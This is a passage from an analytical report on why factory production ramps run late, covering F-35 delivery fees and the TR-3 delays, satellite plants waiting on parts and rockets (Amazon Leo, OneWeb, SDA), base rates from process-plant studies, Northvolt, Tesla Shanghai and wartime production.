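Lockheed could earn a bonus for on-time delivery even when a jet was late. Under the contract for the aircraft delivered between 2021 and 2024, it received part of the fee for any jet up to 60 days late, and the amount fell each day. GAO cannot publish the real sums because they are confidential. If the fee for one jet were $1 million and fell evenly to zero on day 60, Lockheed would still earn $750,000 for a jet delivered 15 days late. Lockheed earned a large share of the available fee on these aircraft.

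When the programme office realised that TR-3 would cost Lockheed nearly all of the fee on the following batches, it changed the contract and redirected the money. More than $100 million went to software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. The change was defensible because Lockheed had no reason to hurry for a fee it could no longer earn, and more laboratory capacity might speed up the software. But it also showed Lockheed that it might get a lost fee back in another form, and GAO concluded that the fees had largely failed to hold the contractors to their delivery dates.

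Pratt & Whitney earned between 37% and 78% of the fees available on three batches of engines, although nearly all the engines were late. Its good results on quality tests and on assembly time per engine outweighed more than $10 million in penalties for lateness. Late parts from suppliers were delaying the start of engine production by four months, and assembly time presumably does not include that wait. A factory can thus cut its assembly time quickly and still deliver later every year.

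Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it was "delivering on our commitments" and investing in its business and digital systems to work faster, but it did not dispute GAO's figures in that statement. Its stronger argument is the programme's scale. Lockheed says in *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) that it builds F-35s five times as fast as any other allied fighter now in production. That rate supports the claim that the line is productive, but it is weak evidence that customers get their aircraft on time.

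### A record year made of old jets

Lockheed delivered 191 jets in 2025, far above its previous record and its stated capacity. The Pentagon's contract agency told Bloomberg that 93 of them had been due in earlier years (*Lockheed's Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat*, 2026). GAO had earlier counted 74 overdue jets delivered in 2025 by May and another 20 still owed from 2024, for a similar total of 94.

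Annual deliveries are therefore a poor guide to factory output. They fell by 31% between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 74% between 2024 and 2025. A three-year average is better, because by May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted every jet parked long-term due to TR-3. Lockheed delivered 399 aircraft from 2023 to 2025, or 133 a year, which is 85% of the 156 a year it says it can build. The average removes most of the effect of the pause, so the line would probably have run below 156 a year even without it, most likely because of parts shortages. The average would understate output if Lockheed had many more unfinished or undelivered jets at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023.

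The three-year average counts an aircraft that can only train pilots as a full unit of output, but Lockheed had delivered no combat-capable TR-3 jets by May 2025. GAO reported that Lockheed expected to deliver the first in 2026. Lockheed's January statement refers to the "completion" of TR-3 in 2025, which may mean that it had released the software, not that the aircraft were ready for combat. In a robot factory, poor software could create the same gap between machines built and machines deployed.

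Late software explains only part of the fall in the F-35 fleet's readiness. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. The share of time in which they could fly all of their missions fell from 38% to 25%. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the fall in 2025 to new jets that couldn't perform their missions because of late software. The officials also cited scarce parts and corrosion, and readiness was already falling before TR-3 jets arrived.

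The June 2026 report also matters for production, because the same suppliers make parts for new jets and for repairs. A 2025 Lockheed study found 48 parts that suppliers could not make in sufficient numbers, including the cockpit canopy, a leading cause of grounded jets. The Pentagon's plan to restore readiness relies on private companies for more than $7 billion in additional parts and other material. Every new jet adds to the demand for spares, so the makers of these parts face the same choice between repairs and the production line as the invented hinge supplier.

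Figures for 2026 are rougher. SlashGear's *The US Military Is Getting 850 New F-35 Fighter Jets* puts total production at 1,387 by September, while Lockheed had described a fleet of almost 1,300 in January. The difference of about 90 would imply a pace of roughly 120 a year, but the true pace may be lower because crashed aircraft drop out of a fleet count and remain in a production total. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported higher F-35 volume in the third quarter than a year earlier, in production and support work combined. It also said that its spending on the next batch had begun to exceed what its contract authorised, so work was again running ahead, this time of the contract.

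On 22 October 2026, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a framework for at least 850 US jets over ten years. Lockheed's *New Framework Agreement for Multiyear F-35 Production and Sustainment* (2026) promises a "continued production rate of 156 aircraft per year", including foreign orders. A year earlier, GAO had urged the Pentagon to check whether Lockheed could make its planned deliveries on time and to adjust the schedule accordingly. The Pentagon agreed but named no new steps.

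Lockheed argues that long-term orders will let suppliers buy materials in bulk and invest in capacity, and it will put at least $7 billion of its own money into the programme. That could ease the shortages, since a supplier has little reason to buy machines for orders that Congress renews only once a year. But Military Times' *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (2026) notes that Congress still has to authorise and fund the deal. The deal averages 85 US jets a year, and Congress funded 47 for fiscal 2026.

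## Satellite factories that wait for parts or for rockets

Lockheed's parked F-35s lacked onboard computers, but even a finished satellite can be stuck waiting for a rocket. When a factory buys its parts and relies on another company for launches, either can be the bottleneck, and the factory's engineers control only the steps in between. Amazon has waited mainly for rockets, and a US military agency has waited for parts. OneWeb, a satellite internet company, waited for its own factory, then for money and finally for rockets.

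### A target that rose faster than output

Amazon Leo, known as Project Kuiper until November 2025, is a planned network of 3,232 internet satellites in low orbit. Amazon builds the satellites in Kirkland, Washington. In October 2022 an Amazon executive said that the plant would eventually make one to three satellites a day and "maybe even a little more", according to GeekWire. That month Amazon published a figure of up to four a day, and by June 2024 it had raised it to five.

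Amazon started up the plant in April 2024. At the formal opening that June, its executives postponed the first launch of operational satellites to the fourth quarter (Reim, *Amazon Unveils Project Kuiper Sat Factory, Delays First Launch*). The launch took place on 28 April 2025, nearly four months after that quarter ended.

The line was slow at first. In spring 2026 the head of the programme, Rajeev Badyal, told GeekWire that "a little over a year ago" the plant had made one satellite a month, working around the clock, and that it could now make "tens" a week. His dates must be imprecise, because Amazon launched 27 satellites in April 2025 and another 75 by mid-August. He was probably describing 2024, so a shortage of rockets was not what limited output for some of that year.

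### Thirty a week, on paper

In January 2026 Amazon asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for more time to launch its satellites. Fierce Network's *Amazon Leo asks FCC for extension to launch satellites for broadband* quotes the filing's claim that Amazon was "capable of consistently manufacturing 30 satellites per week". Amazon said it had slowed production because rockets were late. It had planned more than 20 launches for 2025, but only seven took place. ICQ Podcast's *Amazon Asks FCC for 2-Year Extension in Leo Satellite Deployment Deadline* quotes Amazon's claim that it "could readily have produced a multiple" of the hundreds of satellites it had built.

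Actual output was much lower. Amazon built its 1,000th satellite in October 2026, and it had built at least 27 of them before the first launch. Even if it built all the others after that launch, it averaged about 13 a week, less than half of what it says the plant can make. heise online's *Amazon needs more time to build its Leo satellite network* reports that more than 1,500 employees "manufacture 30 satellites per week", but at that rate they would have built 1,000 in about 33 weeks.

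The explanation about rockets doesn't depend on the figure of 30, though. By early June 2026, 12 launches had put 331 satellites into orbit, according to Amazon's mission list, an average of fewer than six a week since the first launch. A plant that made only 13 a week would still have built satellites faster than rockets launched them. Finished satellites also accumulated, which would not have happened if the production line had been the bottleneck. In March Amazon reported hundreds of flight-ready satellites on standby, and in May GeekWire reported that hundreds were in storage in Florida.

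Idle capacity costs money even when somebody else causes it. If Amazon keeps all 1,500 employees and each costs $150,000 a year, an invented figure, labour comes to about $144,000 per satellite at 30 satellites a week and $333,000 at 13. Amazon also has money tied up in the stored satellites, which earn nothing until they fly.

### The deadline and the waiver

Amazon's licence required it to have 1,616 satellites, half the network, in orbit by 30 July 2026. In January it had 180 and expected to reach about 700 by the deadline. It reached 396, according to *Amazon Leo to Launch 40 More Broadband Satellites Nov. 13* (Keith, 2026). Other counts that autumn range from 391 to 398.

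Under the normal rules, Amazon would have lost the right to launch the rest. The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), an order issued on 5 June, waived that penalty but attached conditions:

- Amazon must still have all 3,232 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2029, or lose the right to launch any that are missing.
- Amazon forfeits the bond it had posted as a guarantee that it would meet the halfway deadline.
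- Satellites launched after 30 July 2026 temporarily lose priority, which decides whose network must work around whose when they share radio frequencies. They regain it when Amazon has half the network in operation, or on 30 March 2028 if that comes first.
- Amazon can bring that date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it has built all the satellites it needs to reach the halfway mark and has bought the launches for them.

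The last condition rewards Amazon for building satellites even if rockets are late. The FCC can demand documents or inspect the satellites to check Amazon's claim. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026) reports that Amazon welcomed the decision.

### How much of the shortfall came from rockets

SpaceX, which runs the rival Starlink network, opposed the request. Advanced Television's *SpaceX continues complaints over Amazon Leo* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling Amazon's inability to meet the deadline "self-inflicted" and reports its argument that such delays are foreseeable. SpaceX gains if a competitor's satellites lose priority, but Amazon's launch contracts partly support the argument. In 2022 Amazon booked 68 launches on three new rockets, Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn, none of which had flown, so its schedule depended on three production ramps besides its own.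 It later bought launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which carried 72 of the 180 satellites Amazon launched in 2025.

Amazon's filing also describes delays before mass production began. Amazon launched two prototypes in October 2023, 12 months later than planned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Wants More Time to Hit LEO Launch Milestone* (2026). They revealed problems that required another nine months of re-engineering. The late rocket thus also delayed the test Amazon needed before it could settle the design. RCR Wireless' *Amazon seeks more time to launch Leo, SpaceX objects* (2026) quotes Amazon's claim that it "either had or could have produced" enough satellites for its original launch schedule. That is hard to reconcile with a redesign that, by Amazon's own account, held up full-scale manufacturing, unless Amazon was referring to a later schedule.

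A rough calculation divides up the blame. At the deadline Amazon was 1,220 satellites short.

| Part of the shortfall | Satellites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that Amazon still expected in January 2026 and that did not happen by July | 304 | 25% |
| At least 14 launches missed in 2025, with 26 to 40 satellites each | 360–560 | 30–46% |
| Remainder, mostly a late start | 356–556 | 29–46% |

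If the prototypes' 12-month wait and the nine months of redesign contributed to the late start in proportion to their lengths, the redesign explains an eighth to a fifth of the whole shortfall. This estimate leaves out the production line's slow first months and assumes the satellite maker caused none of the rocket delays. Even so, rockets probably caused most of the shortfall.

The FCC granted Amazon a waiver, partly because it wants a second large satellite internet network, and left the extension request undecided. An extension would normally have required unforeseen circumstances beyond Amazon's control or an overriding public interest. The FCC did not decide whether Amazon should have foreseen the delays. The order takes the figure of 30 satellites a week from Amazon's filing without confirming it.

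Since then rockets have become scarcer. A New Glenn rocket exploded on its only launch pad on 28 May and is not due to fly again until January 2027. On 15 November a Vulcan rocket failed, destroying 40 Amazon satellites. BGR's *Amazon Lost 40 Leo Satellites During This Failed Rocket Launch* (2026) counts five Vulcan flights since January 2024. Amazon has booked 38 Vulcan flights. Nine days after the failure, an Ariane 6 launched 36 more Amazon satellites, according to Mediasat's *Ariane 6 Launches 36 More Amazon Leo Internet Satellites* (2026).

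To meet the 2029 deadline from there, Amazon must launch about 2,800 satellites in 140 weeks, or 20 a week. Canales (2026) argues in *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation by 2029* that the remaining bookings are not enough. Twenty more Ariane launches with 36 satellites each, 24 New Glenns with 48 and ten Falcon 9s with 24 would carry about 2,100 satellites, about 700 too few.

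### Testing a rate that nobody has run

Amazon may well be able to build 30 satellites a week, but it hasn't shown that it can, because its Kirkland line has averaged 13 at most. Like the invented robot factory, Kirkland could have a slow station that nobody has found yet, perhaps in testing, where Amazon says it cut the time per satellite from months to days. Amazon's suppliers would also have to deliver 30 sets of parts a week, and running the line slowly doesn't test whether they can.

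The most convincing test would be to run the plant at full rate for a quarter, with normal staffing and inspection. That would produce 390 satellites. Amazon still has to build about 2,270 for the first network, so it would eventually need them all. A single record week, like Tesla's in 2018, would be much weaker evidence.

There are good reasons not to run this test. Amazon already had about 600 satellites on the ground in October, and it would have to store and pay for the new ones. A fault that shows up only in orbit would also be in every stored satellite, like the hinge in the F-35 example, and Amazon has already had one such surprise with its prototypes. A plant manager who slows down under these conditions is acting sensibly, even though the capacity claim stays unproven.

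Cheaper evidence would narrow the doubt:

- Completion dates by serial number would show the best month the plant has had, which Amazon has not published.
- Engineers could collect a stock of half-finished satellites in front of one station, run that station at full speed for several days, and then do the same at the next. This would reveal a slow station, though not the breakdowns that add up when all the stations run together.
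- Delivery records would show whether suppliers have ever shipped 30 sets in a week.

The FCC's conditions will not settle the question. To certify half the network by 30 October 2027, Amazon needs about 12 satellites a week from October 2026, if it must also replace the 40 it lost. Finishing the network by 2029 takes about 16 a week. Counting the satellites in a warehouse would not show an inspector how fast Amazon could build them.

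### OneWeb's late factory

OneWeb promised something similar several years before Amazon. In 2015 it chose the aircraft maker Airbus to build its satellites and planned to start launching in 2018. The two companies set up a joint factory beside the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and in 2016 they talked of building 15 satellites a week. When the plant opened in July 2019, the stated rate was up to two a day, or ten in a five-day week. Airbus had built the first six satellites in France, and the first batch from Florida flew in February 2020.

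At ten a week, the plant could have finished the planned network of 648 satellites in about 65 weeks, by the autumn of 2020. But OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, when its investors stopped funding it, and did not launch again until December. Between February 2020 and February 2022, rockets carried 422 Florida-built satellites into orbit, or about four a week. The plant's output was at least that high, since some satellites were waiting on the ground. OneWeb's finances also limited production.

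OneWeb then lost access to its Russian rockets after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian space agency demanded guarantees that OneWeb would not give, and 36 satellites stayed at the launch site in Kazakhstan. OneWeb went eight months without a launch until an Indian rocket carried the next batch in October 2022. By March 2023 it had 618 satellites in orbit, enough for global coverage. Faster production in Florida would not have shortened the gap.

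### Military satellites short of laser terminals

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, buys small military satellites in batches that it calls tranches. It planned the first launch of Tranche 1 for September 2024, but that launch, carrying 21 satellites, took place on 10 September 2025. The agency blamed its contractors' suppliers, and named laser terminals and encryption devices among the scarce parts.

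A laser terminal sends data to another satellite on a beam of light, and each satellite needs several. Few companies make them, and those companies were also ramping up production. Mynaric, a German maker, announced in August 2024 that low yields and component shortages were holding back its output, and cut its revenue forecast for the year by more than half.

In an invented example, a satellite plant can assemble eight satellites a week, and each needs four terminals. The supplier starts 32 terminals a week, which would be exactly enough if they all passed inspection, but only half do. The plant can therefore finish only four satellites a week, however good its own line is. If it keeps assembling eight, it adds four unfinished satellites to its backlog every week, and fitting their terminals later becomes travelled work of the kind seen on the 787.

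Long parts lists make such shortages likely, because small risks multiply across parts as they do across stations. If each of 200 separately purchased parts has a 99% chance of arriving on time, all 200 arrive on time only about 13% of the time. The plant can keep spare stock of cheap parts, but stock is hard to build up when the supplier is the bottleneck.

GAO reported in February 2025 that the SDA had not yet fully demonstrated its laser links in space, although it was already buying later tranches. The SDA planned to spend nearly $35 billion on its satellites through fiscal 2029. The laser terminals were both scarce and still unproven, so a larger supply could have meant more satellites with a fault that nobody can repair in orbit.

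### Where the stock piles up

An outsider can often tell what is holding up a factory without seeing its records. Finished goods in storage suggest that the limit is downstream, at the customer or the launch site. Nearly complete units that all lack the same part suggest an upstream shortage. If full sets of parts are waiting in front of the line, the line itself is too slow.

| Programme | Upstream | Inside the company | Downstream |
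|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo | None cited in its request to the FCC | Nine months of redesign, then a slow first line | Late prototype launch, then most of the delay since April 2025 |
| OneWeb | Not the main cause | Late factory, then bankruptcy | Eight months without a rocket in 2022 |
| SDA Tranche 1 | Laser terminals and encryption devices | Not the main cause | Not the main cause |

The value of more factory capacity depends on which step limits deployment. In December 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a plant at the Port of Seattle that will more than triple its satellite production capacity, while its Kirkland plant was still waiting for rockets. The new plant is for later, larger satellites, and the day after the announcement Amazon (2026) signed a contract for 120 more New Glenn launches to carry more than 5,000 of them from 2029. Assuming a price of $70 million per launch, the rockets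 will cost about $8.4 billion, compared with nearly $2 billion for the plant and a research campus together. At those prices it makes sense to let the factory stand idle some of the time, because flying a rocket half empty wastes far more money. The contract also pays for dedicated launch and manufacturing infrastructure, which addresses the shortage of launches that has limited Amazon Leo.

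## How late ramps usually run, and which ones ran fast

The Model 3, the 787, the F-35 and Amazon's satellites became well known partly because they ran late. A plant that reaches its stated output on time rarely makes the news, so famous ramps show what can go wrong but not how often it does. To estimate how often, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome across a reference class (a set of comparable past projects).

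### Process plants in their first year

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) is one of the most careful collections of data. The US Department of Energy commissioned the study from the research institute RAND to find out how far it could trust estimates for synthetic-fuel plants. It uses confidential data from 34 firms on 44 North American plants that process chemicals, oil or minerals. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had yet proven commercially.

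The firms supplied monthly production figures for 43 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues calculated each plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up as a share of its design (nameplate) capacity. The owners had planned for start-up to last about three and a half months on average, and financial plans usually assume 85% to 95% of design capacity after that. In months 7 to 12 the plants averaged 72%, and 22 of the 43 fell short of 85%.

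| Group | Plants | Average output in months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 43 | 72% |
| No new process steps | 9 | 94% |
| One or more new steps | 34 | 66% |
| Processing liquids or gases | 28 | 84% |
| Processing solids | 15 | 49% |

Performance varied widely, and ten plants ran below half of design capacity. The owners permanently lowered the rated capacity of many of these, and most reported losing money on them. Major improvement after the first year was unlikely without substantial new investment.

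Four characteristics explained about 90% of the variation. In rounded form, the fitted equation is

output (% of design) = 86 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × known balances − 4.1 × waste difficulty − 18 if the plant handles solids

A step counts as new if it uses technology unproven in commercial use. "Known balances" is the percentage of the heat and material equations that engineers took from earlier plants instead of calculating from theory. Waste difficulty is an engineer's rating from 0 to 5. For a liquids plant with three new steps, half its balances known and a waste rating of 2, the equation gives 65%. Without the new steps, it gives 94%.

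A plant's size made no difference, and neither did its total number of steps once Merrow and colleagues accounted for the number of new ones. This qualifies the earlier calculation that a line of 40 ordinary stations, each working 98% of the time, would be stopped for about half the day. Proven steps in these plants seem to have failed so rarely that adding more of them did little harm.

The firms volunteered their data, so the sample may not represent all new plants. Merrow and colleagues also warned against treating the coefficients as exact. For a near-copy with 90% of its balances known and a waste rating of 1, the equation gives an impossible 112%. The penalty for solids reflects ores and powders that clog and wear equipment in chemical plants, so it probably shouldn't be applied to assembly in a robot factory. The effect of new steps is more likely to carry over, because the Model 3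 and 787 also had trouble with new steps.

Terry McNulty, a metallurgical engineer, found much the same in plants that process minerals and chemicals. In 1998 he plotted the output of 41 of them, as a percentage of design capacity, against the time since commissioning. He grouped them into four typical curves, according to *Beyond the Curves* (2025), an article by Hatch, an engineering firm that works with him. Plants on the best curve used mature technology, had finished detailed pilot tests and had experienced supervisors. Those on the second-worst had rushed engineering, design and construction. Those on the worst had prototype equipment in two or more critical units, and their owners did not understand the chemistry.

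Hatch's *Beyond the curves* (2026) reports that McNulty's collection has since grown to more than 150 projects. In a recent count of about 140, roughly half followed the best curve. MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty write in *Mcnulty Curves* that the main causes of success and failure have not changed since 1998. McNulty sorted the plants by their results and then looked for what the plants in each group had in common, so the causes look clearer than they would have in advance. Still, two separately assembled samples each suggest that about half of new process plants perform roughly as intended.

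Slow ramps can take years. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981) studied continuous steel casting when the technology was new. It measured start-up from the first good unit until the plant ran regularly at full capacity, and reported that six years was "not unusual" for plants with new, machine-intensive processes.

### Announced capacity that did not arrive

Merrow and McNulty could study only plants that had been built. The results are much worse when every announced project is counted. Odenweller and Ueckerdt's *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025) tracked 190 projects that planned to start making hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2023. Developers finished on time only 0.3 of the 4.3 gigawatts they had announced by 2021 for that year, or 7%.

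Of the capacity announced by 2021, virtually none was on schedule, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the databases. The result was little better for the capacity still planned in 2022, of which 3% arrived on time. Even where developers had already made a final investment decision or begun construction, they finished only 8% of that capacity on schedule. The next year, 4% was finished on time, or 0.5 of the 12.5 gigawatts announced a year earlier, according to Ueckerdt's later figures on *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a page from the Austrian university IT:U.

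These figures cover the construction lag but not ramp time, since a plant counted as complete once it was operating. Many of the delays happened mainly because hydrogen was expensive, buyers would not sign contracts, and governments were slow to settle the rules, so a factory with waiting customers should do better. Odenweller and Ueckerdt also note that solar panels and wind turbines have not had failure rates like these, because companies build them from many identical, mass-produced units.

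The industry grew by more than 50% a year over the same period, according to IT:U. An industry can therefore miss nearly all of a year's announced additions and still grow fast, because announcements can far exceed what anyone could build. A forecast of stagnation based on the 4% figure would also have been wrong.

Weapons are another reference class, though a less useful one for factories. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes and reports that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. That average includes the time the Pentagon had planned, so it doesn't measure delay. GAO expects it to rise, because several programmes have postponed interim steps but have either kept their delivery dates or not set new ones.

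The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to produce results within five years. By GAO's count, 18 of the 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. Immature technology in a weapons programme is the equivalent of RAND's new process step, and a shorter schedule does not remove it.

### Northvolt

Battery-cell factories resemble RAND's process plants more than car factories do. Machines coat long rolls of metal foil with powder mixed into a paste, then dry and cut them, and a small error in the coating ruins everything made from it. The Swedish start-up Northvolt planned to make 16 gigawatt-hours of cells a year in the northern city of Skellefteå, enough for about 320,000 cars by the conversion Fortune (2025) uses.

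Northvolt's factory made its first cell in December 2021. More than three years later its output still had not passed 1 gigawatt-hour a year, 6% of the plan, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?* BMW cancelled a $2 billion order in June 2024. That September Northvolt cut 1,600 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and in November it sought bankruptcy protection in the United States. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden on 12 March 2025.

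In its statement that day, Northvolt said that cell output had doubled since September and that yield had improved by 50%. If the doubling took six months and brought the plant to 1 gigawatt-hour a year, reaching 16 would have taken four more doublings, or two years at the same pace. Northvolt would have had to pay wages and interest throughout, but it ran out of money first.

Northvolt cited "significant internal challenges in its ramp-up of production", some of which it had expected, according to Global Construction Review. The local newspaper, Norran, recalled that the company had said it was making more cells than ever. That was probably true, but output was only 6% of nameplate capacity.

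Companies in Asia already made lithium-ion cells in enormous quantities, but Northvolt had never run a large cell factory, few people in Sweden had, and the company was trying to make its own cathode material on the same site. Merrow and colleagues found that plants performed worse when the technology was new to the company, and worse still when it was new to the United States or Canada, so a process can count as new even if it is well established elsewhere.

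Even an experienced manufacturer can run well below capacity for years. In April 2019, more than two years after Panasonic began making cells at Tesla's Nevada plant, Musk said Panasonic's lines were producing about 24 gigawatt-hours a year, against a theoretical capacity of 35. That is 69% of capacity, close to the RAND average for plants with new steps, and Panasonic survived the shortfall.

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Northvolt was keeping one line running for the truckmaker Scania while the trustee looked for a buyer. Production stopped on 30 June 2025, according to Evertiq. Ackordscentralen (2025), the trustee's firm, later announced a sale.

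### Why stated dates are too early

Some ramps are late mainly because the target was unrealistic, and some unrealistic targets are honest mistakes. People tend to plan a project from the steps they can foresee, and few plans allow for unforeseen faults. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. The usual remedy is to start with the results of similar projects and adjust from there.

Companies deliberately set stretch targets, such as Tesla's higher figures for Model 3 suppliers. These targets mislead investors and forecasters, who cannot tell how likely a company thinks it is to meet them.

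Firms also gain from optimistic forecasts. Hatch describes how mining projects with cautious forecasts can lose financing to those with bolder ones. Public funding can create a similar incentive. Legis1, summarising another GAO report, describes a Pentagon budget process that requires long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Offices therefore have a reason to commit money quickly, before someone moves it to another programme.

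Competitive bidding favors schedules that are too short, even if every bidder is honest. Suppose five firms bid for one contract and each would need 24 months. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months. If the customer picks the shortest schedule, the winning estimate will be about 17 months on average, so the winner will finish about seven months late on average.

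A company takes even less risk when it states a capacity without a date. Agility Robotics' stated target for its Oregon factory is 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that the factory makes 150 to 500. They treat 60% of the target as the factory's real capacity, one of the few explicit discounts in a published forecast.

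The kind of date matters more to a forecaster than why the date is wrong. A delivery date in a contract with real penalties deserves a smaller discount than a target from a chief executive's speech, and a discount calculated from one kind will be misleading for the other.

### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's second car factory, in Shanghai, is the standard example of a fast ramp. The 168 days people quote for it covers only putting up the building. Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking, in January 2019, to trial production. Tesla signed its agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018 and handed over the first cars at the end of December 2019. The construction lag from commitment to first deliveries was therefore about 17 months, the same as in Texas.

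The first phase of the Shanghai factory had a stated capacity of 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. The table compares Shanghai with the Model 3 lines in Fremont, counting quarters from the start of production. The Shanghai figures are approximate and come from the China Passenger Car Association's monthly sales counts, which may differ somewhat from production.

| Quarter of production | Fremont, cars per week | Shanghai, cars per week |
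|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 187 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 751 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 2,198 | 4,400 |

Average quarterly output at Tesla's Shanghai plant passed the original nameplate capacity in the plant's fourth quarter, so the ramp took nine months if counted to the start of that quarter. Monthly output passed that rate in June 2020, after six months, even though the pandemic had closed the plant for a while that winter. By the autumn, Tesla had raised the listed capacity to 250,000 cars a year. On RAND's measure, output in months 7 to 12 was about 122% of the original capacity and 73% of the new one.

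In the first four quarters of their ramps, Shanghai made roughly 138,000 cars and Fremont made 41,029. Most of Shanghai's advantage came early, because it avoided the nine months Fremont spent at less than a sixth of its target while engineers found out what was wrong with the module line. Shanghai began with a car Tesla had been building for more than two years and a simpler layout designed to avoid Fremont's mistakes. It also began with many imported parts, so at first it copied only part of the production system.

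Nickel refining offers a cleaner comparison between an original plant and its copy. High-pressure acid leaching dissolves nickel out of ore with hot sulphuric acid. Wood Mackenzie's *The rise and rise of Indonesian HPAL* reports that Western companies' plants took an average of five years or more to reach capacity. A Chinese company's plant at Ramu, in Papua New Guinea, took six years. Engineers from the same group then used a very similar design on Obi Island, in Indonesia, and that plant reached nameplate capacity in 12 months.

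The Indonesian plants were also cheaper, at $30,000 to $35,000 per tonne of annual capacity, compared with about $100,000 for the Western ones. They benefited from existing industrial sites that already had ore, power and workers. But plants that ramped up quickly could still open late. In October 2018 a group of companies announced that one such plant would start in 2019 and cost $700 million. It started well over a year late, partly because of Covid-19. Wood Mackenzie gives only an upper limit, $1.5 billion, for the cost of each plant of this generation.

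### Factories in wartime

In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. American factories, which had made about 6,000 in 1940, made about 48,000 and 86,000, or 80% and 69% of his targets. By the standard applied to the Model 3, the ramp fell short, but it was also one of the fastest expansions of a complex product on record.

The most famous of the new plants, Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, began badly. In 1941 Ford agreed to build the B-24, a heavy bomber that Consolidated Aircraft was already producing, and Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, proposed to make one an hour. Ford built the vast factory for this purpose, and the first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942. People were calling the plant "Will It Run" by the end of that year, when it had made only about 56.

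The B-24 was a proven design, but nobody had built bombers the way Ford meant to. Ford cut hard steel dies like those it used for cars, which were worthwhile only if the part stayed the same, and the Army kept changing the aircraft. Workers left almost as fast as Ford could train them, partly because they couldn't find housing nearby. The Army and Ford eventually grouped design changes into batches, made other changes at separate modification centres, and moved some work to other plants. Output reached about one bomber an hour in 1944, roughly a year and a half after the first aircraft, and peaked at 428 in a month.

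Denain and Rivière collected several cases in which sudden demand forced industries to expand. Their table gives the factor by which annual output grew each year, before and after the shock. The last column gives the doubling time in months at the post-shock rate, calculated as 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor).

| Case | Before | After | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
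| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that shocks speed up annual growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The factor is about 1.2 for drones and far above 2.2 for synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing. They use the 1.4 to 2.2 range to forecast robot output.

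Denain and Rivière chose industries that did expand, so the table shows what is possible, not what usually happens. The table also covers whole industries, and a country that keeps opening plants can double its tank output every six months even if each new plant takes a year to ramp. Growth that fast usually ended with the war, so nobody knows how long it could have continued.

### What the fast ramps had in common

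Using a product and process already in production comes closest to explaining why some ramps ran fast. Shanghai and Obi Island copied both, while Willow Run copied only the product and struggled for more than a year. In RAND's study, the nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of design capacity. Solar and wind, the exceptions Odenweller and Ueckerdt identified, are industries that make the same unit over and over.

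Experienced suppliers matter for a related reason, since problems at any plant that supplies parts carry over into the ramp. Tesla could ship parts to Shanghai from suppliers that had already ramped up production for the Model 3. Many of Boeing's 787 partners lacked that kind of experience.

Converting a spare plant shortens construction time more than it shortens the ramp. When the US government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, it freed buildings, machine tools and hundreds of thousands of trained workers at once. The gain is smaller in peacetime. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more to build a new one.

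Governments also waived rules or decided faster. Shanghai issued permits quickly and let Tesla become the first foreign carmaker to fully own its factory in China. The effect of these decisions is hard to separate from that of the city's other help, such as with land and loans. Indonesia's government supported its nickel plants but would not let them dump waste in the deep sea, and the search for an alternative delayed them somewhat and raised their cost.

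Nearly every fast ramp had guaranteed demand, but so did several slow ones, including the F-35, which had a committed buyer for its entire run, and Northvolt, which had a $2 billion order from BMW. A firm needs assured sales before it can sensibly order machines for an unbuilt plant or pay suppliers to expand. But orders don't fix production problems such as a faulty coating machine, and customers leave if they wait too long.

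### The four late ramps compared

| Case | What was promised | Planned time | Slip | Slip ÷ planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3, best week | 5,000 cars in a week by the end of 2017 | 6 months | 6 months | 1.0 |
| Model 3, quarterly average | The same | 6 months | 15 months | 2.5 |
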